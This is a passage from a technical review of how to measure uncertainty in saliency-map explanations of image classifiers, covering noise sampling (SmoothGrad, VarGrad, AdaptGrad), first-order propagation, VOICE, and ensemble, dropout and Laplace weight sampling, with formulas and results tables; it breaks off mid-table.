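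Which method is most stable also depends on the source of variation. Of the three methods Ghorbani and colleagues tested, Integrated Gradients was the most stable under changes to the input, but it is mediocre under retraining. Grad-CAM at the last layer is the most stable under retraining, partly because it averages the gradient over a whole feature map and passes it back through very few layers. Grad-CAM at an intermediate layer passes the gradient back through more layers and is less stable in all three networks. Part of Grad-CAM's stability comes from its low resolution, since a map with 14 by 14 cells has no fine detail that could vary.

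The classifier can matter more than the saliency method. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which have learned to ignore small worst-case changes to the pixels. They added noise to 1,735 ImageNet photographs and compared each noisy image's plain gradient map with that of the clean image. The average rank correlation was about 36 times higher for the adversarially trained networks. The ratio could be this large only because the ordinary networks' correlation was close to zero. Adversarial training also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.6 to 56.3 per cent.

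Bansal and colleagues also found that smoothing an ordinary network's maps made them harder to tell apart from those of an adversarially trained network, though the two differed in accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points. As they averaged over more noisy copies, the SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 came to resemble the plain gradient maps of the adversarially trained one, with SSIM up to 1.4 times as high as before smoothing. Guided Backpropagation had a similar effect, raising the average SSIM from 0.239 to 0.377.

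## Measuring variation with one trained network

A single trained network is enough to measure how its saliency maps vary with the input and with the contrast class. The standard way to measure variation with the input is to add noise to the image many times and recompute the map each time, though a formula based on derivatives can sometimes replace the sampling. VOICE measures variation with the contrast class by taking the variance over maps for rival classes. None of these methods samples the weights, so they don't show how the map would vary across retrained networks.

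### Recomputing the map on noisy copies

The sampling procedure works with any saliency method:

1. Compute the map for the clean image $x$ and record the predicted class $c$.
2. Draw $N$ noise images $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_N$, taking every value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add each one to $x$.
3. Compute $M_c(x+\varepsilon_k)$ for every noisy copy, always for class $c$.
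4. At each pixel, take the mean and the variance of the $N$ scores.

For plain gradients, the mean across the noisy copies is the SmoothGrad map and the variance is the VarGrad map. Every map is computed for the same class because the prediction may change on some copies, and the variance would otherwise mix maps for different classes. Recording how often the prediction changes is useful because, if it changes on many copies, the noise is too strong to count as a small change to the input.

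Rescaling the maps before step 4 can distort the variance. Many programs stretch each map to run from 0 to 1, so one extreme pixel in a copy shrinks all the other scores in that copy's map. Such pixels are common. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few gradients are far larger than the rest, and they capped scores at the 99th percentile to keep the displayed maps from being almost entirely black. It is safer to divide all $N$ maps by one number taken from the clean map and to cap only the finished picture.

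Taking absolute values can also make a noisy pixel look reliable. Suppose the derivative at some pixel is pure noise, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is then infinite, which is correct for a pixel with no consistent influence. If the software takes absolute values first, the mean becomes 0.80 and the standard deviation 0.60. The coefficient falls to 0.76, which looks like a moderately reliable positive score. In a map of absolute gradients, a pixel that carries no signal should therefore have a coefficient of about 0.76.

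Using more copies gives more precise estimates of the mean and the spread, but it doesn't reduce the spread. If a pixel's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across 50 copies, the standard error of its mean is $0.2/\sqrt{50}\approx0.028$. With 800 copies, the standard error falls to 0.007, while the standard deviation stays near 0.2. The standard deviation measures explanation uncertainty under input noise, while the standard error measures only how much the averaged map would change if someone repeated the procedure with new random draws.

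For the averaged map, 50 copies are a reasonable start. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that the average lies within a distance $e$ of its limit with probability at least $1-q$ if

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{G}{e}\right)^2\ln\frac{d}{q}$$

where $G$ is the largest possible length of the gradient, $d$ is the number of pixel values and $C$ is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many copies, whereas a larger image adds very few. They don't give a value for $C$, so the result supplies a rate and not a number to use, and in their own experiments far fewer copies were enough than the theory requires.

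A SmoothGrad map can look stable while its individual scores are still changing as more copies are added. Bansal and colleagues compared maps made from 50 copies of an image with maps made from 100, 200, 500 and 800 copies of the same image. The similarity was close to 1 throughout for adversarially trained networks and consistently lower for ordinary ones. In their example image, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the 50-copy and 800-copy maps was more than five times as large for an ordinary ResNet-50 as for the adversarially trained one, although the maps looked stable.

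Estimating the variance takes more copies than estimating the mean. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of an estimated standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2(N-1)}$, which is 10 per cent at 50 copies and 5 per cent at 200. Gradients that jump at kinks are harder to handle, because a sample can miss the jumps. If a pixel's score jumps on one copy in a hundred, the chance of missing the jump is 61 per cent with 50 copies and 13 per cent with 200. If the sample misses it, the variance map shows the pixel as more stable than it is.

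Besides missing the worst case, sampling gives results that depend on the type of noise used. Independent noise at every pixel is a fair model of sensor grain, but not of compression, lighting changes or slight camera shifts.

### Choosing the noise scale

The noise scale $\sigma$ determines what the variance measures. To study a real source of noise, one can measure its size, for example from repeated photographs of the same scene, and set $\sigma$ to match. Most users instead follow Smilkov and colleagues and set $\sigma$ to 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range. Smilkov and colleagues chose that range by eye for averaged maps, so it is a poor basis for an uncertainty estimate, and they added that the best level depends on the image.

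No single noise percentage suits all data. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) used different noise levels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A percentage is also ambiguous unless the pixel scale is clear. Ten per cent of the range is 0.1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, but about 0.48 after the usual ImageNet preprocessing, when they run from −2.12 to 2.64.

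A larger $\sigma$ makes the averaged map more stable but less specific to the image. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the distance between the limiting averaged maps of two images is at most proportional to $G/\sigma$ times the distance between the images. They also prove that, in the limit, SmoothGrad gives the same map as fitting a linear model to the scores of the noisy copies. The map therefore describes the network's average behaviour over the noisy images, which are not very close to the original. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ on 150,528 pixel values almost always puts the copy at a distance of about 39 from the original, since $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx38.8$.

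Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain why maps made at different noise scales can contradict each other. Suppose that, as one pixel's value $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the score contains a ripple $\sin(2\pi\omega t)$ that rises and falls $\omega$ times. The slope of the ripple swings between $-2\pi\omega$ and $2\pi\omega$, so fine ripples dominate a plain gradient even when they barely affect the score. Averaging over noise multiplies the slope by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$, which suppresses the finest ripples first. For ripples of equal height, the product is largest at

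$$\omega=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma}$$

or about 16 ripples for $\sigma=0.01$ and 1.6 for $\sigma=0.1$. Each noise scale therefore picks out a band of frequencies. (These are frequencies in the score as a pixel's brightness changes, not the fineness of detail in the picture.) A pixel with a fine, steep effect can outrank one with a broad effect at a small $\sigma$ and fall below it at a large one.

Mehrpanah and colleagues apply the same filter to averages of squared gradients, which they recommend over signed ones. The ripple is a counterexample to that step. Once the noise covers several ripples, the squared slope averages to half its peak value, however large $\sigma$ becomes. Since the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, the fine ripples that SmoothGrad removes from the averaged map reappear in the variance map. A smooth SmoothGrad map may therefore have a large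 variance, which readers can't see if they are shown only the averaged map.

They propose two remedies for the dependence on $\sigma$. For each image, the first chooses the scale at which the filter best matches the classifier, but it relies on the doubtful formula for squares. The second, SpectralLens, averages over scales from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, neither remedy improved the deletion score, for which lower is better. The score was 0.157 for squared gradients at a fixed scale of 10 per cent of the range, 0.169 for SpectralLens and 0.187 for the matched scale. The matched scale did help on a set of food photographs.

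To measure uncertainty, it is better to compute the variance at several scales, say 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the range, and show how it changes. Averaging over scales would hide disagreement that the user needs to see. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that the variance will change greatly with scale for ordinary networks. When they moved $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3, the rank correlation between the SmoothGrad maps was 2.5 times as high for an adversarially trained GoogLeNet, an older CNN, as for an ordinary one.

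### Which altered images to average over

Gaussian noise produces pixel values that no photograph can contain. At a noise level of 20 per cent, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, found that 12.6 per cent of the noisy pixel values in 1,000 ImageNet images were outside the valid range. They argue that these values leave noise in the SmoothGrad map that no number of copies can remove. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise scale:

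$$\sigma_i=\frac{\min(x_i-x_{\min},\;x_{\max}-x_i)}{\sqrt2\,\operatorname{erfinv}\!\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\big)}$$

Here $\operatorname{erfinv}$ is the inverse error function and $c$ is a confidence level. They recommend setting $c$ to 0.95, which makes the denominator 2.24. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel then gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.22, a dark pixel at 0.1 gets 0.045, and a fully black or white pixel gets none.

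AdaptGrad's noise may help to produce a cleaner average, but it is awkward for estimating uncertainty. AdaptGrad never perturbs a black background, so the variance leaves out the map's sensitivity to changes there. A grey object on that background receives strong noise, and its scores may vary more just for that reason.

In *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) set each pixel to zero with probability $p$ instead of adding noise, compute the absolute gradient of the thinned image, and average over many such images. People can still recognise many pictures with 80 per cent of the pixels missing, and in a ResNet-50, thinned images had features closer to those of natural images than noisy images did. The best values of $p$ were between 0.6 and 0.8. Averaged over 100 images, the method scored higher than SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient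 on every network they tested.

The score in that comparison was "explanation certainty", the probability of the image given its map. Luo and colleagues estimate a lower bound on it from the mutual information between the two, which measures how much the map reveals about the image. This is not the opposite of explanation uncertainty, since a map that traced the photograph's edges would score well whatever features the classifier used. Their theory has a similar problem. They conclude that the ideal samples follow the distribution of natural images, but averaging gradients over unrelated photographs would give every image the same map, which would reveal nothing about any of them.

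They raise a real concern about networks trained on noisy images. After they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with added noise and brightness changes, its SmoothGrad maps looked worse, and they suggest that the network had learned to ignore the perturbations. Smilkov and colleagues found the opposite in 2017: training with noise made maps sharper for both a digit classifier and a large ImageNet network. Both groups judged the maps by eye, so it is still unclear whether training with noise improves them. Either way, low variance under a kind of noise used in training may not extend to other kinds.

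One can also compute the variance over thinned images instead of noisy ones. With 70 per cent of the pixels removed, however, the variance measures how much the map depends on which parts of the image remain, rather than how stable it is under small changes.

### Propagating noise with a formula

Sampling has to start again for each noise scale. First-order propagation avoids this by treating the map as a function of the image and approximating it by a linear function near $x$:

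$$M(x+\delta)\approx M(x)+J\delta,\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{\partial M_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian of the map. Each entry is the rate at which the score at pixel $i$ changes with the input value $x_j$. If the noise $\delta$ has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the standard rule for linear functions gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(M(x+\delta)\big)\approx J\,\Sigma\,J^\top$$

For independent noise of equal size at every pixel, this covariance is $\sigma^2JJ^\top$. The diagonal contains the variance of each pixel's saliency score, and the other entries show which scores rise and fall together. Once $J$ is known, changing $\sigma$ only rescales the matrix. $\Sigma$ can also represent correlated noise, such as a colour cast. For the class score $x_1x_2$, the gradient is $(x_2,x_1)$, so noise in one pixel passes to the other pixel's saliency. The formula gives each saliency score a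 variance of $\sigma^2$, which is exact because this gradient is linear.

The obstacle is the size of $J$. Estimating it by finite differences means changing one input value at a time and recomputing the map, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 150,528 extra maps. With one saliency score per pixel, $J$ has about 7.6 billion entries, or 30 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The method is more practical for coarse maps. A 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map has only 196 scores, so automatic differentiation can compute $J$ in 196 backward passes.

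Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, compared the formula with sampling on two small problems. They used a simple CNN to classify MNIST digits and a small fully connected network to predict the fuel consumption of cars from nine features in the Auto MPG data set. They tested five saliency methods and noise scales from $10^{-6}$ to 0.5. They added noise to the input in some runs and to the weights of the last layer in others, and averaged the results over ten random examples from each data set.

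Their summary measure, the Mean Uncertainty in the Explanation, is the sum of the variances divided by the number of scores $m$ and by the squared length of the original map:

$$\text{MUE}=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_M)}{m\,\|M(x)\|^2}$$

Here $\Sigma_M$ is the covariance matrix of the map and $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. The squared length already grows with the number of scores, so also dividing by $m$ makes larger maps look more certain. If every score in two maps has the same relative variation but one map has four times as many pixels, the larger map's MUE is a quarter of the smaller one's. MUE can therefore be used to compare noise scales at a fixed map size, but not to compare maps of different sizes.

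Three patterns appeared: the two estimates agreed, both were near zero, or the sampled variance stayed high as the noise shrank.

| Noise added to | Data | Maps | Variance from sampling | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights | both | all five | proportional to $\sigma^2$ | agrees |
| Input | both | Occlusion | proportional to $\sigma^2$ | agrees |
| Input | Auto MPG | Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients | proportional to $\sigma^2$ | agrees |
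| Input | Auto MPG | Plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation | near zero at small $\sigma$ | zero |
| Input | MNIST | all four gradient-based maps | stays high as $\sigma$ falls | falls with $\sigma^2$ |

The agreement for weights is limited evidence that the linear approximation is accurate. A network's score and the gradient of that score with respect to the image are both linear functions of the last-layer weights, so the approximation is exact for the plain gradient when only those weights vary. The experiment did not test noise in earlier layers, which could switch ReLU units on and off and make the approximation inexact.

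The results for Auto MPG are near zero because small noise that doesn't switch any ReLU unit leaves the gradient constant, so its variance is zero. Input×Gradient still varies in this case because it multiplies the constant gradient by a noisy input.

### Why the variance stays high on MNIST

On MNIST, reducing the noise below a certain scale hardly lowered the variance of the gradient-based maps any further. Chiaburu and colleagues traced this plateau to ReLU. When they removed the ReLU units from the CNN, the plateau disappeared for all four methods. They suggest that ReLU limits how sensitive the maps are to the input, but the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ gives a more specific explanation.

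The first component of its gradient is 1 if the first pixel is the larger and 0 otherwise. Let $\Delta=x_1-x_2$ be the gap between the pixels, and add independent noise of scale $\sigma$ to both. The first pixel is still the larger with probability

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the variance of each gradient component is $P(1-P)$. At a tie, $\Delta=0$ and $P=\tfrac12$, so the variance is ¼ no matter how small the noise is. Even the faintest noise decides which pixel wins. The first-order formula gives 0 because the gradient is constant on both sides of the kink.

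| $\sigma$ | Variance at a tie | Variance with a gap of 0.01 | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.182 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | below $10^{-11}$ | 0 |

The formula can also overestimate the variance when $J$ is estimated with finite differences. If a step of size $h$ crosses the kink, the estimated derivative is $1/h$ and the predicted variance is $(\sigma/h)^2$. With $h=0.0001$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the predicted variance is 10,000, but the variance of a number that is always 0 or 1 can't exceed ¼.

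A plateau that continues down to extremely small noise points to ties, not just nearby kinks. If the gaps in a network were spread evenly around zero, smaller noise would change the sign of fewer of them, and the average variance would fall in proportion to $\sigma$. On a log-log plot of variance against $\sigma$, a slope of 2 therefore suggests a smooth map, a slope of 1 scattered kinks, and a slope of 0 exact or nearly exact ties. Ties are plausible in MNIST because its backgrounds are uniformly black, so many units receive identical inputs. If ties cause the plateau, it should disappear when a single fixed pattern of very faint noise is added to the image and the sampling is repeated with still fainter noise.

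LIME and the sampling version of SHAP show a plateau for a different reason. They draw random masks, so their maps change between runs even when the image doesn't. Running them several times on the clean image measures this part of the spread. *UbiQVision* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) applies Dempster-Shafer theory to the instability of SHAP maps of medical images. The theory gives a lower and an upper limit for the support behind a claim instead of a single probability.

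Chiaburu and colleagues propose that users report the uncertainty with confidence when the two estimates agree, and that a large difference may mean the explanation method is unreliable. The second claim goes too far, because a difference mainly shows that the linear approximation has failed, and the sampled variance may still accurately measure how much the map varies. For a ReLU network, sampling should be the main estimate. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses first-order propagation as a reference for judging maps of a network's uncertainty under Monte Carlo dropout. That reference needs the same caution, since a correct map could differ from it where kinks matter.

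### Variation between contrast classes

Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) designed VOICE (Variance Of Induced Contrastive Explanations) to work with any saliency method that uses gradients. It keeps the image and the network fixed and varies the class that the prediction is contrasted with. The network first predicts a class $P$. For every class $Q$ with a softmax probability above 0.00001, the user then computes a map of "why $P$, rather than $Q$?" by replacing the class score with a loss that compares $P$ with $Q$ and backpropagating that loss. The uncertainty map is the variance of these maps at each pixel, rescaled for display. On a test photograph of a cat and a dog, lowering the threshold further made no visible difference.

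The variance of a network's output can be split into a part that a masked version of the image accounts for and a remainder. Prabhushankar and AlRegib argue that the usual tests of saliency maps, which mask the image and rerun the classifier, address only the first part, and they intend VOICE to capture the remainder. Their argument makes the variance between contrastive maps a plausible stand-in for the remainder, but it doesn't prove that the two are equal.

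What VOICE measures is clearer from its loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_Q$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_Q)}{\partial x}=\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial S_Q}{\partial x}$$

The sum is the same for every $Q$, so it doesn't affect the variance. For signed gradient maps, the VOICE map is therefore exactly the variance of the ordinary gradient maps of all the listed classes, and the predicted class has no special role. For Grad-CAM, this holds up to the final ReLU. A bright pixel affects the plausible classes differently, which is useful to know, but its score for the predicted class may still be stable.

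Prabhushankar and AlRegib summarise the uncertainty map with two numbers. The first, intersection over union (IoU), measures its overlap with the saliency map. It is the number of pixels above a threshold, usually 0.1, in both maps, divided by the number above it in at least one. A high IoU means that the variation between the network's classes falls in the same regions that the explanation highlights. The second is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the mean of the uncertainty map divided by its standard deviation across pixels. If a tenth of the pixels have the value 1 and the rest 0, the SNR is 0.33. If half have the value 1, it is 1. A high SNR here means that the uncertainty is widely dispersed, whereas in Woerl and colleagues' work on retrained networks it means that the maps are reproducible.

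VOICE was tested on 500 ImageNet photographs with five CNNs and the Swin Transformer, which computes attention within small windows of the image. The table gives the averages for Grad-CAM.

| Network | IoU, correct predictions | IoU, wrong predictions | SNR, correct predictions | SNR, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.533 | 0.624 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.716 | 0.788 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
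| ResNet-18 | 0.723 | 0.830 | 1.40 | 1.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.394 | 0.523 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.589 | 0.786 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| Swin | 0.715 | 0.752 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

Both measures were higher for wrong predictions in all five CNNs, including with the other three methods tested (SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM). However, these are differences between group averages, so they don't show how well either measure can be used to identify individual mistakes. Networks also tend to spread their probability over more classes when they are wrong, which gives VOICE more classes to compare. The measures may therefore largely duplicate information in the softmax probabilities, and the natural check would be to compare them with the highest softmax probability.

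The overlap measure gave a mixed result for Swin. It was 14 per cent lower for wrong predictions with Grad-CAM++ and 13 per cent lower with Guided Backpropagation. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this to enlarging Grad-CAM++ maps from a 7 by 7 grid, which creates false overlaps, and show that the expected difference returns at thresholds of 0.4 and above. But ResNet-18's maps also come from a 7 by 7 grid and show no reversal, and Guided Backpropagation needs no enlargement. Anyone using the overlap measure should fix the threshold in advance because, on this evidence, it can change the direction of the result.

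On CIFAR-10C, a set of test images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, the two measures followed the network's log-likelihood for the correct label under blur and reduced contrast, but not under JPEG compression. They have the advantage of not requiring the correct label. They are less suitable for ranking saliency methods. Guided Backpropagation had an overlap of only 0.047 on AlexNet, compared with about 0.5 for the other methods, mainly because its maps are almost entirely black.

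A single example suggests a use for the full VOICE map that neither number captures. Prabhushankar and AlRegib altered the photograph of the cat and the dog so that VGG-16 changed its prediction from "bull mastiff" to "boxer". The Grad-CAM map still highlighted the dog, but the VOICE map moved from the area around the dog's face to the cat's face. The overlap measure would miss this change because the two maps now highlight different animals.

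Rescaling the VOICE map also hides how large the variance was. When a network is very confident, few classes pass the threshold and their maps may hardly differ, but the rescaled heatmap can look as bright as one from an ambiguous picture. The map should therefore come with the maximum variance before rescaling and the number of classes compared.

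## Measuring variation across plausible models

To measure how a map depends on the network's weights, one computes it several times for the same image and class, each time with a different set of weights that fits the training data about equally well. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, treat the resulting maps as samples from an explanation distribution:

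$$M^{(s)}=M_c\big(x;W^{(s)}\big),\qquad W^{(s)}\sim q(W),\qquad s=1,\dots,T$$

Here $q$ is a probability distribution over weights. Ideally it would be the posterior, which gives the probability of each set of weights given the training data. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a realistic network, so every method in use replaces it with a distribution that is easier to sample.

Networks that predict the same class can have different saliency maps. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) gives an example with electrical signals instead of images. Three networks drawn from an approximate posterior correctly classified a signal containing both a flicker and a sag (a temporary drop in voltage). Their maps differed in whether they attributed the decision to the flicker, the sag or both.

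### What each sample stands for

The common methods differ mainly in what they vary and how many times they train the network.

| Method | What varies between maps | Training runs | What one sample represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | starting weights and order of the data | $T$ | a network that training could have produced |
| Monte Carlo dropout | which units are switched off | 1, with dropout | the trained network with some units missing |
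| DropConnect | which weights are set to zero | 1, with DropConnect | the trained network with some connections missing |
| Flipout | every weight, drawn from a learned normal distribution | 1, with a special loss | one draw from that distribution |
| Laplace approximation | every weight, drawn from a normal distribution around its trained value | none beyond the original | a nearby network that should fit about as well |

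All of them also need $T$ maps. Twenty plain gradient maps take 20 backward passes, but 20 Integrated Gradients maps with 50 steps each take 1,000.

Flipout belongs to variational inference, which learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big)-\mathbb E_{q}\big[\log p(y\mid x,W)\big]$$

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior $p$, a weight distribution chosen before training. The second term rewards sampled networks for predicting the training labels. Flipout gives each image in a training batch its own random weights with little computation.

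Sampled networks can be worse classifiers than the network they are meant to represent. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) used variational inference to convert several deepfake video detectors into Bayesian networks. On one test, an EfficientNet detector's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 90.9 per cent, while a ResNet-18's rose from 94.1 to 95.3 per cent. Maps from the Bayesian EfficientNet would describe a classifier that makes many more mistakes than the original. The accuracy of the sampled networks is therefore worth reporting alongside the spread of their maps.

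With dropout, the spread depends directly on a setting. Suppose that dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, with each unit off with probability $p$ and the remaining units scaled up by $1/(1-p)$. If $g_{ij}$ is the part of pixel $i$'s gradient that passes through hidden unit $j$, the variance of the gradient is exactly

$$\operatorname{Var}(M_i)=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j g_{ij}^2$$

For a pixel that acts through a single unit, the standard deviation is half the gradient when the dropout rate is $p=0.2$ and equal to the gradient when $p=0.5$. Because the spread changes with the dropout rate even when the network and data stay the same, spreads are comparable only at the same rate. The formula also shows that a pixel with large gradients tends to have a large spread.

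The Laplace approximation has a similar weakness. It makes the distribution narrow for weights whose change would quickly increase the loss and wide for the others. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to a small CNN for electrical signals and found the raw spread far too wide. To narrow it, they multiplied the estimated curvature by $1.75\times10^{10}$, a factor they chose to make the sampled networks' confidence match the confidence observed on validation data. This fits the spread of the weights to the predictions, which doesn't guarantee a realistic spread of the maps.

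Chen and colleagues also prove that drawing more samples can reduce only part of the error. For a pixel whose score always lies between 0 and 1, the mean over $T$ independent samples differs from the mean under the true posterior by at most

$$W_1(P,Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2T}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term is the Wasserstein distance between the true distribution of maps $P$ and the sampled one $Q$, which is roughly how far one would have to move the maps of one distribution to turn it into the other. More samples leave it unchanged, and nobody can usually measure it. At 95 per cent confidence, the second term is 0.61 for five samples and 0.30 for 20. These are worst cases, but a five-member ensemble is also a weak basis for estimating spread. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of its standard deviation is about 35 per cent.

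### Relevance propagation in Bayesian networks

*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) proposed an early way to carry a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty over to its explanations. It used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as its example, but the approach works in principle with any saliency method. LRP uses the weights and activations to distribute the class score backwards through the layers to the pixels, keeping the total the same at every step. For ReLU networks, the simplest version, LRP-0, gives the same map as Input×Gradient.

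Bykov and colleagues (2021) prove that for plain gradients, LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients, the average of the sampled maps equals the map of the average output. This saves a lot of memory because the user can compute one map at a time instead of holding all the sampled networks at once.

The result relies on these methods being linear in the network's output, so it does not generally hold for Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or absolute gradients. It also applies only to the output that the user differentiates. A Bayesian classifier normally averages its samples' softmax probabilities, whereas most maps are computed by differentiating class scores. The average of those maps explains the average score, and it can rank the pixels differently from a map of the average probability.

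### Eight combinations on a small CNN

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) made the most systematic comparison on images in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*. They trained a small VGG-type CNN on CIFAR-10 and on FER+, a dataset of faces with eight expressions. The network has three blocks, each containing a convolution, batch normalisation and max pooling, followed by two fully connected layers. They sampled weights with a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect and Flipout, and drew saliency maps with Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. For each pixel $i$, they computed the mean $\mu_i$, the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the coefficient of variation $\sigma_i/\mu_i$ of the $T$ scores, and displayed each as a heatmap.

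In their example images, a truck and a surprised face, Guided Backpropagation gave high means and low standard deviations on the parts that seemed relevant, while Integrated Gradients gave scattered, noisier maps. They concluded that Guided Backpropagation works well with any of the four sampling methods. The abstract of the workshop version, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), repeats that Guided Backpropagation's maps have low uncertainty. That low spread may not be informative, however, because a method that responds little to the model's weights will also produce it.

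They also tested the maps by insertion and deletion, ranking pixels first by the mean and then by the standard deviation. The table shows their results averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for deletion.

| Weights | Map | Insertion, by mean | Insertion, by standard deviation | Deletion, by mean | Deletion, by standard deviation |
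|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Guided Backpropagation | 0.537 | 0.534 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Ensemble | Integrated Gradients | 0.547 | 0.542 | 0.606 | 0.571 |
| Dropout | Guided Backpropagation | 0.551 | 0.541 | 0.320 | 0.323 |
| Dropout | Integrated Gradients | 0.582 | 0.571 | 0.368 | 0.354 |
| DropConnect | Guided Backpropagation | 0.585 | 0.562 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| DropConnect | Integrated Gradients | 0.594 | 0.575 | 0.365 | 0.345 |
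| Flipout | Guided Backpropagation | 0.586 | 0.557 | 0.301 | 0.299 |
| Flipout | Integrated Gradients | 0.598 | 0.589 | 0.334 | 0.337 |

Ranking pixels by the standard deviation of their importance across the networks works almost as well as ranking them by mean importance. For trucks, the ensemble with Guided Backpropagation scores 0.78 on insertion when pixels are ranked by standard deviation and 0.80 when they are ranked by mean. Averaged over all classes, the standard deviation ranking is at most 0.03 worse on insertion, and on deletion it equals or beats the mean ranking in six of the eight rows. On FER+, the same combination scores 0.30 on insertion with either ranking, and on deletion it scores 0.32 with standard deviation and 0.33 with the mean.

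The raw standard deviation of saliency scores across networks partly tracks importance. One likely reason is that the networks' scores differ in scale. If two networks produce the same map but one network's scores are all twice as large, the standard deviation is highest where the scores are highest, even though the networks agree about which pixels matter most. Dividing each map by its norm before computing the standard deviation removes this effect, but it also removes any real difference in overall strength. A standard deviation map can look much like a saliency map, so readers who see it alone may think its bright areas are uncertain when they are simply important.

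The link is weaker in Chen and colleagues' work on electrical signals. They measured how well a map's highest-scoring positions overlapped with the known location of a disturbance. For the seven types of disturbance that tested localisation properly, the overlap was 0.30 for the mean of an ensemble's occlusion maps and 0.10 for their variance. The CIFAR-10 result may therefore not hold everywhere, though this test doesn't contradict it, because it uses different data and measures localisation instead of the effect on the class score.

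Which saliency method scores better also depends on the metric. With all four ways of sampling weights, Guided Backpropagation has the better deletion score and Integrated Gradients has the better insertion score. The preference for Guided Backpropagation therefore rests mostly on its low spread and on the appearance of its heatmaps.

The ensemble's scores are a further reason for caution. If the same content replaces the missing pixels in both tests, a random order of pixels should give equal scores for insertion and deletion, because one curve is the other in reverse. With Guided Backpropagation, the ensemble scores 0.537 for insertion and 0.554 for deletion, so by this standard its maps are no better than random. The comparison is rough because insertion started from a noisy image and deletion may have filled the gaps differently. Including a random ranking in the same tables would have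 allowed a direct comparison.

Differences in scores between classes seem to reflect the classifier as much as the maps. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro say frogs have the best explanations and dogs the worst. With the ensemble and Guided Backpropagation, frogs have the highest insertion score, 0.86, but their deletion score of 0.65 is the second worst. Dogs have the lowest insertion score, 0.30, and the best deletion score, 0.41. A classifier that gives frogs high scores even when much of the picture is missing would produce this pattern whatever the maps showed. On FER+ there was no consistent trend, and with Flipout the class score sometimes rose as supposedly important pixels were removed.

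For FER+, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro also differentiated the output for the true expression instead of the predicted one, and the heatmaps hardly changed. They suggest this was because most sampled networks predicted the true expression anyway. Fixing one class for all samples is still safer, as it is with noisy copies of an image. In a further test on house prices, LIME gave somewhat higher coefficients of variation than Guided Backpropagation for several features.

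### Dividing the spread by the mean

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro propose the coefficient of variation as a single map that combines an explanation with its uncertainty. It cancels the tendency of large scores to vary more, but it fails when the mean is near zero. Suppose that five networks give these scores to three pixels:

| Pixel | Scores from the five networks | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
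|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.90, 0.70, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
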